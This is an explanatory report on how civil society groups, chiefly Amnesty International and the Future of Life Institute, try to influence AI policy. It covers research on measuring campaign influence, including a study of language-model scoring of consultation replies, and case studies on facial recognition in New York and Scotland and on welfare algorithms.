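# Civil society campaigns and public forums in AI governance: Amnesty International, the Future of Life Institute and the evidence on what works

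## What campaigns and public forums do in AI policy

Civil society organisations, often called NGOs (non-governmental organisations), are bodies outside government and business that act for a cause or a group of people. In AI policy they investigate how governments and companies use the technology, publish what they find, answer official requests for comment, go to court, buy advertising and lobby legislators. They don't vote in parliaments or sign treaties, so anything they achieve depends on someone else's decision. In a public forum, a government (or sometimes a company or university) asks outsiders what they think, either through an open call for comments or by bringing residents together to discuss a question.

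Amnesty International and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) both want binding rules on AI, but they differ in almost everything else that might matter to a campaign, including who funds it and which dangers they consider most urgent.

### Amnesty International and the Future of Life Institute

Peter Benenson, a British lawyer, founded Amnesty in 1961 with a newspaper appeal for people whose governments had jailed them for their opinions or religion. Amnesty International now describes itself as a movement of more than 10 million people in over 150 countries, with more than 50 national sections. That figure is imprecise, since its finance page still gives 7 million, and about 1.7 million people donated in 2023. For Britain, Amnesty International UK's *Our current membership and supporter figures* (2026) separates about 74,000 members and regular givers from 186,000 people who act on its petitions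 and 1.3 million social media followers. Amnesty International raised €370 million in 2023, the vast majority of it in small private donations, and spent €383 million. It takes no money from governments or political parties for its research and campaigning, according to Amnesty International UK's *Frequently asked questions*. The budget also covers torture, refugees, protest and many other issues, so the total doesn't show how much Amnesty spends on AI.

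Amnesty International mainly fears that states will use AI to watch, sort and punish people who already have little protection. Its *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling (scoring people by algorithm to predict fraud, crime or other conduct) in policing, social security and migration. It argues that officials cannot observe future crime or fraud, so the builders of these systems train them on stand-ins, using re-arrest in place of re-offending or honest mistakes on a benefits form in place of fraud. Those stand-ins reflect whom the authorities were already checking, so the system sends investigators back to the same people. Amnesty concludes that better engineering cannot solve the problem, and it wants the ban to cover simple rule-based scoring and cases where a human makes the final decision. It also claims that data good enough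 for such predictions will never exist, which is partly a forecast.

A month earlier, Amnesty International had gone further in *Violations in the Shell* (2026), calling for a ban on standalone generative AI systems built on unlawful web scraping, the automated copying of personal and other data from the internet. The systems it examined included ChatGPT, Gemini, Midjourney and DeepSeek. If courts shared Amnesty's view of what is unlawful, the ban would cover some of the world's most popular AI products.

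FLI is a much younger American non-profit, founded in 2014 and run at first by volunteers. Future of Life Institute's *About us* now lists a full-time staff of more than 20, most of them in policy, outreach and grantmaking. FLI has more than 70,000 newsletter subscribers rather than a membership like Amnesty's. Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* show $45.2 million in contributions for 2025, with a single donor providing 99% of revenue. Judging by the figures, that donor must be the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit on whose board FLI's executive director sits. In Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, FLI names Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as its largest donor by far because of an unconditional gift in 2021, and says he has no role in its decisions. Neither document connects Lightcone's money to that gift.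 FLI refuses donations from governments, Big Tech and AI companies.

Both organisations claim independence, on different grounds. Losing any single donor would do Amnesty little harm, while FLI depends on a fortune that, by its account, came without conditions. A minister could fairly ask whom FLI speaks for. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications to reach people who never joined it, more than its payroll of $5.0 million. Its largest expense was $26.7 million in grants to other charities.

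FLI's main fear is catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Its policy staff work in Washington, California, Brussels, New York and Geneva, and the Future of Life Institute's *Policy and Research* lists a treaty on autonomous weapons and a new international agency to govern AI among their aims. The agenda has widened, with papers in July 2026 on child safety and on whether the law should treat AI systems as persons. But FLI's focus still differs greatly from Amnesty's, and this affects the methods each chooses. Amnesty can bring a person who lost her benefits to a journalist or a judge. FLI's worst cases have not happened, so it has to rely on expert judgement, smaller incidents and public worry. Its success is also harder to measure, because a prevented catastrophe is hard to distinguish from one that was never going to happen.

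### Education, participation and pressure

The methods that both groups use fall roughly under three heads.

Educational work aims to inform people through reports, courses, toolkits and films. For example, Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025) teaches journalists and community groups how to uncover and challenge the algorithms that governments use on welfare claimants, visa applicants and others. Amnesty warns in the toolkit that evidence of harm will not bring change unless somebody follows it up with advocacy, campaigning or litigation.

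Participation means taking part in a process that somebody else runs. In a public consultation, a government openly invites written or oral comments on a policy. FLI responded to one in April 2026, on a draft EU regulation about evaluations and enforcement proceedings under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. For a citizens' panel, the organisers choose residents by lot so that the group mirrors the population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. A larger or longer panel is usually called a citizens' assembly. People who answer consultations, by contrast, select themselves, and *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) describes them as mostly policy insiders who already know how to get a hearing.

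Campaigners use pressure to make their demands hard to ignore. Inside lobbying is direct contact with officials and legislators through meetings, briefings and draft amendments. Outside pressure works through the public, using petitions, open letters, protests, press work and advertising. In March 2026, for example, Amnesty International UK publicly urged the police in Scotland to drop their plans for facial recognition. Lawsuits are also a form of pressure, but they work differently because judges are supposed to decide cases on the law rather than on public support. According to its newsletters, the Future of Life Institute submitted an amicus brief, which is a submission by someone who is not a party to the case, in the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI.

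These categories overlap. FLI's AI Safety Index, in which outside experts assess the safety practices of leading AI companies, both informs readers and embarrasses companies that score poorly. FLI reported that five leading companies answered the index's survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition. This is a limited response, well short of changing a practice. Campaigns also combine methods deliberately. Amnesty International Ireland's *Who We Are* describes investigating abuses, lobbying governments, mobilising supporters and training people to claim their rights, and a single campaign can involve all four. When such a campaign succeeds, even the people who ran it have difficulty working out which part was responsible.

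### Where outsiders can enter a decision

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near monopoly on proposing EU laws. Its officials normally consult the public before they draft a proposal. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member states. A lead member of the Parliament drafts amendments, then a committee votes, followed by the full chamber. National officials bargain in the Council's working groups. Once the Parliament and the Council each have a position, they negotiate with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. The Parliament and the Council must both approve the outcome.

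The Parliament is the easiest institution for outsiders to reach, because its members publish their amendments and need arguments for them. The trilogues are the hardest stage to reach, so a campaign can win a vote in the Parliament but fail to keep what it won in the final text. When Amnesty welcomed a ban on "abusive" surveillance in June 2023, and complained that it left out refugees and migrants, the Parliament had settled only its negotiating position. Campaigns still have work to do after a law passes, because the Commission has to write detailed rules and guidance. FLI submitted its April 2026 feedback at this stage, which gets little press coverage but determines much about how the law is enforced.

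In the United States, federal agencies make binding rules through notice and comment, which Aaronson and Moreno trace to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may comment on it. The agency then issues a final rule with its reasons, and a court can strike the rule down if officials ignored a serious objection. A well-documented comment can therefore help persuade the agency or support a later lawsuit.

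Much federal consultation on AI carries no such duty. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency that advises the president, asked for comments on AI models whose weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) anyone can download. It was gathering views for policy advice, not proposing a binding rule. The same was true when FLI wrote recommendations for President Trump's AI Action Plan. Officials could study such submissions or ignore them, and the commenters would have had little basis to sue.

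State bills give campaigns more opportunities to influence policy. A legislator introduces the bill, often with help from outside groups on the wording, and committees hold hearings where the public can testify. Both chambers must pass the same text (except in Nebraska, which has only one chamber), and the governor then signs or vetoes it. Legislators can override a veto, usually with a supermajority. A campaign might win every vote in the legislature and still lose to a veto, and a few phone calls from a large employer may influence the governor more than a petition does. A signed law can still be preempted, meaning that a federal law or order overrides or blocks it.

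International talks can be harder still. States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so one government can block the rest. NGOs may attend, speak and brief diplomats, but they have no say in the decision. At a New York forum that FLI co-sponsored with six governments and several international bodies, ministers and UN officials called on states to begin negotiating a binding instrument at the convention's November review conference. Such support makes it diplomatically harder for a government to refuse, but any member can still do so. States can also act outside the convention. The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote, and willing states can write a treaty among themselves, as they did for landmines in 1997, though the countries with the most weapons may not join.

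### What officials promise when they ask

The Spectrum of Public Participation is the most common way for people who run public forums to state how much power they are handing over. It comes from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a body for practitioners. The version published by IAP2 (2018) has five levels, each with a goal and a promise.

| Level | What officials aim to do | What they promise the public |
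|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give people balanced, objective information about the problem and the options | To keep people informed |
| Consult | Get feedback on analysis, options or decisions | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the input influenced the decision |
| Involve | Work with the public throughout, so that officials understand and consider its concerns | To reflect those concerns directly in the options, and report how the input influenced the decision |
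| Collaborate | Treat the public as a partner at every stage, including the choice of the preferred option | To build the public's advice into the decision as far as possible |
| Empower | Leave the final decision to the public | To carry out what the public decides |

On the IAP2 spectrum of public participation, officials give up the decision only at the last level. An open call for comments on AI policy is normally at the "consult" level, while a citizens' panel can be at any of several levels, depending on what its sponsor commits to beforehand. The Australasian branch of IAP2 insists that the lower levels are legitimate when goals, time or resources call for them. At the "consult" level, officials should tell people what difference their comments made. Checking whether they did is a fairer test of a consultation than asking whether the government followed the comments, and an outsider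 can do it. Aaronson and Moreno applied the spectrum to AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States and found no working feedback loop in any of them.

The bottom level of the IAP2 spectrum, informing people, may soon be removed. IAP2 (2026) surveyed practitioners on a revision of the spectrum until June. In *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates*, Susanne Bankhead (2026) reported that a working group had submitted its recommendations in late July and that approval was still pending. Bankhead, a communications consultant who took part in the discussions, explains that informing people would become a supporting activity at every level, since one-way communication gives nobody influence over a decision. Amnesty's toolkit makes nearly the same point from the campaigner's perspective.

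The spectrum describes only the participation that officials offer, so it leaves out forms of outside pressure such as lawsuits and advertising campaigns. A high level on the spectrum also does not prove that anything changed, since a government can collaborate with a panel on a decision it has already made.

Both organisations are confident that their work has effects. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) calls the EU's AI law a milestone "that we helped shape through years of dedicated policy work". As evidence that it is effective, Amnesty International cites the testimony of people it has tried to help and cases in which governments changed their laws and practices. Either may well be right, but governments change laws for many reasons, companies and rival campaigns lobby at the same time, and an organisation that lives on donations has an interest in reporting victories.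 A campaign that seems to have failed could also have stopped something worse. The open questions are which of these methods changed which laws, treaties, official practices or opinions, and how anyone outside the organisations could tell.

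## How a campaign could change a rule, and how researchers test whether it did

Political scientists were arguing about outside influence on laws long before AI became a political issue, and they still disagree. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) described decades of research on interest groups as often inconsistent and slow to build on earlier findings. But the field offers several explanations of how a campaign might work, each with conditions that an outsider can check.

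### Routes into a decision

Most problems never reach a minister, so a campaign often has to start by getting its problem noticed. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as separate streams of problems, policies and politics. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise the theory, change becomes possible in a policy window, an often brief opportunity to join the streams. A scandal over a welfare algorithm might open one. Campaigners need a solution ready beforehand, because nobody can draft a good bill in the week after a scandal, and they need somebody in office who wants to use it. Many windows close without any change. A campaign can also get a whole parliament talking about AI and still see a rival's solution pass. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts a policy as adopted only once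 decision makers have chosen it over competing ideas and made it official.

Inside lobbying may work by supplying what officials lack. Hall and Deardorff thought the evidence didn't fit well with two common explanations, that lobbyists change legislators' minds or buy their votes. Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them and so don't need persuading. In an earlier analysis that Hall and Deardorff discuss, farm groups appeared to win votes on a 1985 bill by raising their contributions by only $180, which the two suggested was an implausibly low price for a vote.

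They argue instead that lobbying is a subsidy. A legislator cares about many issues but has too little time and too few staff to work on them all. A lobbyist supplies research, political intelligence and labour on one issue, which lets her do more on it without changing her opinions. This would explain why legislators welcome think tanks and charities that have no campaign money or mass membership, a description that fits FLI fairly well. To use this route, an NGO needs an ally in office who is short of time, and it needs material good enough for her to use. It will rarely convert an opponent this way. Its influence is also hard to detect, because the ally was already pursuing her own goals. Her vote for the NGO's position is therefore not evidence of influence, and any effect would appear in amendments she would not otherwise have had time to write.

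Outside pressure can work by changing what politicians believe about voters. For *Outside Lobbying* (1998), Kollman interviewed more than 90 interest group leaders and policymakers in Washington and compared the groups' positions with opinion data. He found that leaders mostly go public when they think their position is already popular, though there were important exceptions. Their campaigns usually draw politicians' attention to an opinion that people already hold.

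*Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave 2017) tested whether politicians respond to such signals by showing 269 elected politicians in Belgium television news items about a demonstration for a more humane asylum procedure. The researchers varied how respectable, united, numerous and committed the demonstrators looked in the version each politician saw. The sociologist Charles Tilly had claimed that these qualities impress people in power, but nobody had tested his claim. Numbers and unity had the most effect, changing how important the politicians thought the issue was, which position they took and what they intended to do about it. The politicians' existing beliefs still mattered a great deal, and politicians who intend to act may not go on to amend a law. Unity may be especially hard for AI campaigns to show, because groups such as Amnesty and FLI have very different aims. Politicians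 can also misread the signal, because a group with a minority view has an incentive to look more popular than it is.

A theoretical model in *Lobbying, inside and out* gives another reason for caution. In the model, a politician chooses how far a reform goes, and interest groups use inside lobbying to influence its content and outside lobbying to affect whether it survives. As a result, inside spending goes together with compromises, and outside spending with comprehensive reforms. If real politics works at all like this, a loud campaign alongside a strong law is weak evidence that the campaign made the law strong, because the ambitious bill may have attracted the campaign.

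Campaigners can also try to change who takes part in a dispute. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, argued that a fight between two people changes when a third joins, whatever the third person does. The side losing a private dispute therefore has a reason to involve the public and appeal to government, while the winning side would rather keep it private. A benefits claimant will probably lose alone against a welfare agency, but the odds change if a newspaper, a trade union and a data protection authority get involved. The newcomers might side with the opponent, however. There must also be a public authority with enough power to intervene, and the issue has to survive competition from bigger ones. Schattschneider thought this competition more dangerous than a direct attack by opponents, so a war or a recession could harm an AI campaign more than any company's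 lobbyists. He presented these ideas as a way of looking at politics and did not think anyone could prove them.

Later research gives him some support. *Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, 2024) examines how technology companies tried to influence the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how online platforms handle content. It cites earlier work suggesting that quiet deals between industry and officials become harder to sustain once an issue is prominent, because industry's involvement alone can make the result look illegitimate.

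When a government ignores its own citizens, other governments may be able to influence it. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described this route in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), and scholars call it the boomerang. Activists blocked at home ask international NGOs for help, and the NGOs persuade foreign governments or international bodies to put pressure on the government that blocked them. Amnesty, with its many national sections, is well placed to work this way. But the foreign governments must care enough to act, and the target must have something to lose by refusing. Both conditions look hard to meet when the target is the United States or China, where most of the leading AI developers are.

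The theory is also dated. *From Transnational to Transcalar*, E-International Relations' account of a 2022 book that revises the theory, describes how governments cut off local groups' foreign funding and how groups in countries including Egypt, Russia and India then closed or moved. Meanwhile, activists in poorer countries have become better at using their own institutions. Mayan beekeepers, for example, joined with local businesses and challenged a multinational corporation in the Mexican courts.

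### The case for doubt

Companies can use all of these routes too, and they usually have more to spend. Gorwa and colleagues report that the technology sector has become the biggest lobbying spender in both the United States and the EU, ahead of fossil fuels, tobacco, pharmaceuticals and defence. Its companies hire former officials and fund academic research. They can promise a politician jobs in her district or threaten to withdraw a product. On complicated subjects, officials sometimes delegate the details to industry experts, who help write the rules their employers must follow. If Hall and Deardorff are right, a richer lobby has more influence even when it changes no minds, because it can do more of its allies' work for them.

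NGOs that took part in European AI negotiations have also described this imbalance. For *Beyond Code* (2024), Ki, Long and colleagues interviewed six civil society representatives about the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. The groups had formal ways to participate but often struggled to get anyone to consider their expertise. Technical discussions and a lack of money also hindered them. The researchers had identified 17 possible interviewees, and the 11 they didn't interview might have given different accounts.

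Evidence that companies try to capture AI policy is easier to find than evidence that they succeed. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, researchers at four universities read 100 news stories published around the EU's final negotiations on the AI Act and three global AI summits. They found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture, in which regulators come to act for companies instead of the public. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. The researchers said they could not establish a causal link between these attempts and citizens' loss of influence. The count also misses any lobbying that journalists did not find out about.

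Companies sometimes lose despite their money. Gorwa and colleagues note that watchdogs tend to write much more about lobbying that succeeded than about lobbying that officials rejected. Companies also disagree with one another. Microsoft, which sells mostly to businesses, often wants different rules from Facebook, and small firms that depend on a large platform may lobby for rules against it. American companies have fewer European jobs to bargain with, and some scholars think the EU's system produces compromises while the American one produces outright winners. An NGO may therefore only have to find the companies that would gain from the rule it wants, and it rarely has to outspend a united industry.

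Another objection is that officials may hold consultations and panels mainly to make a decision they have already made look legitimate, which critics call "participation washing". Officials are probably most tempted to do this when the decision will be unpopular. An NGO that takes part lends its name to the result and uses staff time that could have gone into a lawsuit.

This is a real risk, but officials who want legitimacy can still learn something, and outsiders can't observe their motives. Outsiders can check whether participants received the feedback promised under the IAP2 spectrum, and whether the important options were still open when the call went out. Even a sham consultation might help campaigners. Schattschneider argued that procedures that delay a decision give people occasions to agitate, which helps widen the conflict. Ki and colleagues likewise concluded that NGOs with little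 say in the formal process could still have influence by setting the agenda and applying public pressure, though this conclusion rests largely on the NGOs' own accounts.

Finally, campaigns may ask for changes that were coming anyway. Kollman's finding that groups tend to go public when opinion is on their side makes this quite likely. But popular ideas regularly die because nobody does the work of turning them into law. Even when a law is certain to pass, a campaign can still make a large difference to its definitions, exemptions and penalties. These points narrow the question of whether a campaign mattered, but they don't answer it for any particular law.

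### Measuring influence

To test whether a campaign changed a rule, researchers need the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the campaign. They can't observe this directly, so they use several imperfect substitutes.

The most easily computed is preference attainment, which measures how close the final decision is to what an organisation asked for. Take an invented AI bill, and suppose that researchers place each version of it on a scale of strictness from 0 to 100. An NGO wants 100 and an industry association wants 10. The government proposes a bill at 40, and parliament passes a law at 60. The formula is:

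attainment = 1 − (distance between the position and the outcome ÷ 100)

The proposal is 60 points away from the NGO's position, so the NGO starts with a score of 0.4. The law is 40 points away, which raises the NGO's score to 0.6. The industry association's score falls from 0.7 to 0.5. It looks as if the NGO won, though by this measure industry still got half of what it wanted.

Now suppose that parliament would have reached 55 without any campaign, perhaps because an election had brought in members who wanted stricter rules. The campaign then explains only 5 of the 20 points by which the bill moved. Other assumptions give very different answers:

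| Strictness without the campaign | Actual law | NGO's attainment, from proposal to law | Points due to the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 |
| 55 | 60 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 5 |
| 30, because industry weakens the bill | 60 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 30 |
| 25, because industry weakens the bill | 40 | 0.4 to 0.4 | 15 |

The first three rows have identical attainment figures, but the campaign's effect ranges from nothing to more than the whole visible change. In the last row, the NGO appears to have achieved nothing, although it prevented a 15-point loss. Attainment measures satisfaction with the result, so an organisation that was merely lucky can score as high as one that had influence.

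Bargaining tactics also distort the figures. If the same NGO had asked for 70, its attainment would have risen from 0.7 to 0.9, making it look much more successful even though the law was the same. Someone also has to decide that industry's position is a 10, and real laws cover many issues that don't fit on one scale. Still, the method's big advantage is that researchers can apply it to hundreds of organisations and issues at once, including the failures that nobody would choose for a case study.

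Process tracing tests causation more directly, by using documents and interviews to reconstruct the steps by which a demand did or did not reach a decision. Suppose the NGO emailed a clause to a legislator in March, she tabled it in May in nearly the same words, and it survived the final negotiations. The case for influence is fairly good if her notes from February show that she had planned nothing of the kind, but it fails if they already contain the same clause. Gorwa and colleagues used the kind of material this research needs, including freedom of information requests and the EU's register of lobbyists.

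Researchers often can't trace a campaign's influence through trilogues and other closed meetings. Matching wording can come from a source that both campaigners and lawmakers had read, and interviewees tend to remember their own part as larger than it was. The work is also slow, so researchers study few cases and are likely to pick famous ones. Even a complete record of a campaign's influence can't rule out that another group would have proposed the same clause soon after.

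The remaining method is to ask officials, legislators and rival lobbyists which organisations mattered, and to treat their answers as a measure of each organisation's reputation for influence. This is cheap and can detect influence that left no written record, such as a decisive phone call. But insiders may name whichever groups are most visible or won the last fight, and officials have little incentive to admit that a lobbyist swayed them. Groups can also build their reputations by claiming victories in press releases, and researchers may then record those reputations as evidence of influence.

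Using the methods together helps because their errors are partly different, but a famous NGO that campaigned for a popular measure could still score well on both attainment and reputation without having changed anything. Random assignment deals with the counterfactual much better, which is the main strength of Wouters and Walgrave's experiment. The politicians who saw a small demonstration show roughly what the others would have thought without the large one. This kind of evidence is more useful for studying beliefs than legislation, because researchers cannot observe the same law being decided both with and without a campaign.

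### Letting a language model read the replies

To measure preference attainment, researchers need to know each organisation's position, and consultation replies are an obvious source. Reading hundreds of replies by hand takes a long time. A language model can score them quickly and gives nearly the same score each time, but this consistency doesn't show that the scores are correct.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tested that trust on the European Commission's AI consultation. They collected 857 submissions from February 2020 to April 2021. The organisations or people behind 348 of these had also answered survey questions about how concerned they were about safety and rights, and how important they considered explainability (whether people can understand how an AI system reached its result). The researchers had a version of Qwen3.5, a large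 language model, score each text from 0 to 5 on the same three subjects in five separate runs.

The five runs agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients above 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement. But they matched the survey answers very poorly, with correlations of 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights, where 0 means no linear relationship. The model's rights score was nearly as closely related to the survey answers on explainability as to those on rights, so it may have reflected a general tone of concern.

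The correlations were low partly because the researchers had asked the model whether a text talked about safety risks, whereas the survey measured how concerned the respondent was about them. An organisation can discuss safety at length because the consultation calls for it, without being especially worried. The researchers then rewrote the instructions, telling the model to predict the survey answers and giving it examples, but the correlations still only ranged from 0.05 to 0.16.

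The mismatch also differed by type of respondent, which is a more serious problem for anyone measuring influence. On a standardised scale, 38 business associations expressed one point more concern in their texts than in their survey answers. Fifteen public authorities expressed 0.7 points less, and the 65 NGOs showed no clear difference. Associations may want to look responsible to regulators and investors, but Batzdorfer and Santagiustina say their data cannot establish a motive. The survey is also an imperfect measure, since its wording and respondents' wish to give respectable answers affect the results. They also tested only one model on one consultation.

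In the invented example, an error of this kind could change which group appears to have done better. Suppose that the industry association filled its reply with worries about AI risk, and a model therefore placed the association at 40 on the strictness scale when it wanted 10. Its attainment under the final law would be 0.8 instead of 0.5, and researchers would conclude that industry had done better than the NGO. The model would have mistaken concern about AI for support for strict rules, and running it another five times would not reveal the mistake.

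Batzdorfer and Santagiustina chose not to keep adjusting the model's instructions until its scores matched the survey. A good match would have shown that the model could predict answers to that questionnaire, but not that it could identify what an organisation wants. The usual check, comparing the model's scores with those of human readers, has the same weakness if the readers, like the model, were scoring how much a text talks about risk.

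## Amnesty International's record on facial recognition and welfare algorithms

Amnesty's campaigns against police and welfare technology usually follow the same order. Its researchers work out what a system does, often with journalists or local groups who have obtained documents or code. Amnesty then publishes a report in which it describes the people harmed and argues that the authority is breaking human rights law. Members sign petitions and write to politicians, and Amnesty lobbies for a ban or goes to court. These steps leave dated documents, so outsiders can compare what Amnesty asked for with what happened next, and can often see who else was involved.

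### Ban the Scan in New York

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of faces. Amnesty launched Ban the Scan, a global campaign against the technology, in January 2021, starting with New York. Amnesty International Canada's *Ban dangerous facial recognition technology that amplifies racist policing* calls for a total ban on its use for mass surveillance by police and other government agencies, and on its development, sale and export for that purpose. Boston, Portland and San Francisco had banned police use before the campaign began. Those bans showed that the demand was realistic, but they weren't a result of Amnesty's campaign.

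The launch centred on Derrick Ingram, who co-founded a social justice group. In August 2020 dozens of officers tried to enter his apartment and arrest him, accusing him of assaulting an officer by shouting into a megaphone at a protest. One of them was caught on camera holding a "Facial Identification Section Informational Lead Report" that matched Ingram's face to an Instagram photo. The police left after he livestreamed the scene and a crowd gathered. The case gave Amnesty a sympathetic person and a document to point to, much more than most surveillance campaigns have, but one case can't show how often the police used facial recognition this way.

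Amnesty's website then helped residents comment on the police department's surveillance policies, and online volunteers began mapping cameras. Amnesty International UK announced the results in February 2022. The count was more than 15,280 cameras at intersections, including 3,470 in the Bronx, according to the Bronx Times article *NYPD must hand over 2,700 surveillance docs on 2020 BLM protests*. Amnesty and its partners also found that people in areas with more police stop-and-frisk searches were more exposed to facial recognition, and that in the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, areas with more non-white residents had a higher concentration of cameras.

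The map shows where the police could use facial recognition, not where they did. The police could also reply that they put cameras where they record the most crime. Amnesty would answer that crime records partly reflect where officers have looked for crime, and the map alone can't show who is right.

The campaign's most solid result came from a lawsuit over records. In September 2020 Amnesty asked the New York Police Department (NYPD) for documents on its surveillance of that year's Black Lives Matter protests, and the police refused. In July 2021 the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a local privacy group, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel sued on Amnesty's behalf. According to ID Tech Wire, the request covered more than 30 million documents, and the police called it unreasonably burdensome. Negotiations cut the number to 2,700. A judge ruled for Amnesty in 2022, but the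 police had no deadline and could still withhold a document if they explained why, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD to produce biometric monitoring of protesters*.

Amnesty and S.T.O.P. published their first findings in November 2025, more than five years after the request. Amnesty International's *USA* (2025) lists several that are embarrassing for the police. The NYPD had stopped tracking the technology's accuracy in 2015 after finding that the error rate was too high. On New Year's Eve 2019, it used facial recognition on two men in Times Square after someone reported them for not dancing and for speaking a Middle Eastern language. These examples are hard to dismiss because they come from the NYPD's own files, but the groups chose which records to highlight, so they don't show how common such searches were.

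Amnesty clearly helped bring about the disclosure, because a court ordered it in a case brought in Amnesty's name, though S.T.O.P. and the law firm did much of the work. The order covered only disclosure, so the police could keep using the technology.

By November 2025 the campaign had not won its ban. Amnesty's coalition had included a state senator, Brad Hoylman, and the city's Public Advocate from the start, but nearly five years later it was still asking the city council to pass bans and the mayor to stop police use. Encouragingly, two city measures had majority sponsorship, though sponsoring a bill is much easier for a council member than passing it. Amnesty reported no progress on a state law.

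Amnesty has also closed its global petition for a ban. It thanked supporters for an "incredible wave of support", but Amnesty International's *Ban The Scan* gives no signature count or result. If politicians respond to numbers, as Wouters and Walgrave found, the count would help an outsider judge whether the petition could have mattered.

### Scotland

Amnesty International brought its Ban the Scan demand to Scotland before police there had adopted live facial recognition, which scans everyone who passes a camera and compares their faces with a watchlist in real time. Police Scotland has been considering the technology, although in 2020 a subcommittee of the Scottish Parliament found "no justifiable basis" for investing in it, according to Biometric Update's *Amnesty International urges Scotland to ban live facial recognition for law enforcement*.

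In spring 2025 Police Scotland and two oversight bodies surveyed the public about live facial recognition. The Scottish Police Authority's *National Conversation on Live Facial Recognition* (2025) records 2,694 responses, with 49% comfortable with police use and 48% uncomfortable. In August senior officers told the authority that they had decided to move ahead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Police Scotland confirms intentions on future use of Live Facial Recognition* (2025).

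Within days, fourteen organisations, including Amnesty, called on the police to abandon the plan. Their statement, which Amnesty International UK published, presented the 48% as "almost half" of Scots. This gave the survey too much weight, since the police themselves said they would need recognised polling methods before making a decision. In October Amnesty wrote to the police, the police authority and the justice secretary, and gave its members a template letter to send to their representatives in the Scottish Parliament.

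Early in 2026 Police Scotland consulted on a draft strategy for fingerprints, DNA and facial images, which included an objective called "Maximising Technology". On the day the consultation closed, Amnesty International UK's *Scotland* expressed alarm at the word "maximising" and repeated Amnesty's demand that the police drop live facial recognition. The Scottish Police Authority's *Police Scotland and SPA Forensic Services Joint Biometric Strategy* (2026) reports that 17 organisations replied, including Amnesty, and that five of them disagreed with the objective. One organisation suggested that the police "entirely remove" the word. Of the 1,023 members of the public who responded, 83% supported the objective, but they were self-selected and three-quarters were 55 or older.

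In the revised version, the objective became "Safer Communities through Ethical Use of Technology". The timing and wording fit Amnesty's complaint, but the police didn't identify who suggested the change, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch had also replied. Amnesty achieved at most a better heading, since the word "maximising" is still in the text below it and the police are still assessing live facial recognition. Officials did publish the comments and mark the changes, which roughly matches the "consult" level of the IAP2 spectrum.

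The police say the technology helps officers find wanted people, missing people and those who may be dangerous, and that an officer reviews each match before anyone acts on it. *Live facial recognition under 'active consideration' for football disorder* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that Chief Constable Jo Farrell also argued for using it against football disorder in a meeting with the justice secretary. Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner and an independent critic of the current rules, disagrees with Amnesty about the remedy. He supports giving the police access but wants the Scottish Parliament to legislate first.

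Scotland has nevertheless moved slowly. In February 2026 nobody had decided whether to adopt the technology, and a decision could take another 18 to 24 months, according to *Live Facial Recognition* (Hay, 2026), written for the police authority. Police Scotland would first have to produce a code of practice, impact assessments and a business case. In October the force was planning an internal demonstration for November. William Webster, who oversees police biometrics in England and Wales, expects Scottish police to deploy the technology eventually, according to *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech* (O'Sullivan, 2026).

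Amnesty may have contributed to this delay, but it opposes the technology throughout the United Kingdom, and English forces have still gone ahead. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment for late November, with help from South Wales Police. In 2020, the Court of Appeal had ruled that the South Wales force's use of facial recognition broke privacy, data protection and equality law. Something besides Amnesty's opposition must explain why Scotland is different. Plausible explanations include the 2020 parliamentary finding, the authority's demanding approval process, and a resolution against the technology by the governing Scottish National Party's conference.

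### Welfare algorithms in four countries

Welfare agencies use risk scores because they can't investigate every claim. Suppose an agency has time for 1,000 checks and 2% of claims are fraudulent. Checking at random would uncover about 20 frauds. If a model selected claims with a fraud rate of 8%, the same staff would uncover 80 and investigate fewer honest people for each fraud they found. Supporters also argue that a model is more consistent than an official relying on a hunch. But 920 of the people checked would still be innocent, and most of them might come from the same few groups.

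In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a system to detect childcare benefit fraud that used non-Dutch nationality as one of its risk criteria. According to Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), the authorities treated many parents harshly for minor errors or for no error at all, and wrongly made people repay money. In its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty concluded from the nationality criterion that the system directly discriminated on grounds of race, and found that single parents on low incomes suffered particularly.

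The entire Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but Amnesty's report did not cause this, since it came out that October. Journalists, the parents' lawyers and members of parliament had already exposed what happened, and a parliamentary inquiry had reported in December 2020. Amnesty contributed a legal analysis and a powerful example for other campaigns, including its own lobbying on the EU AI Act.

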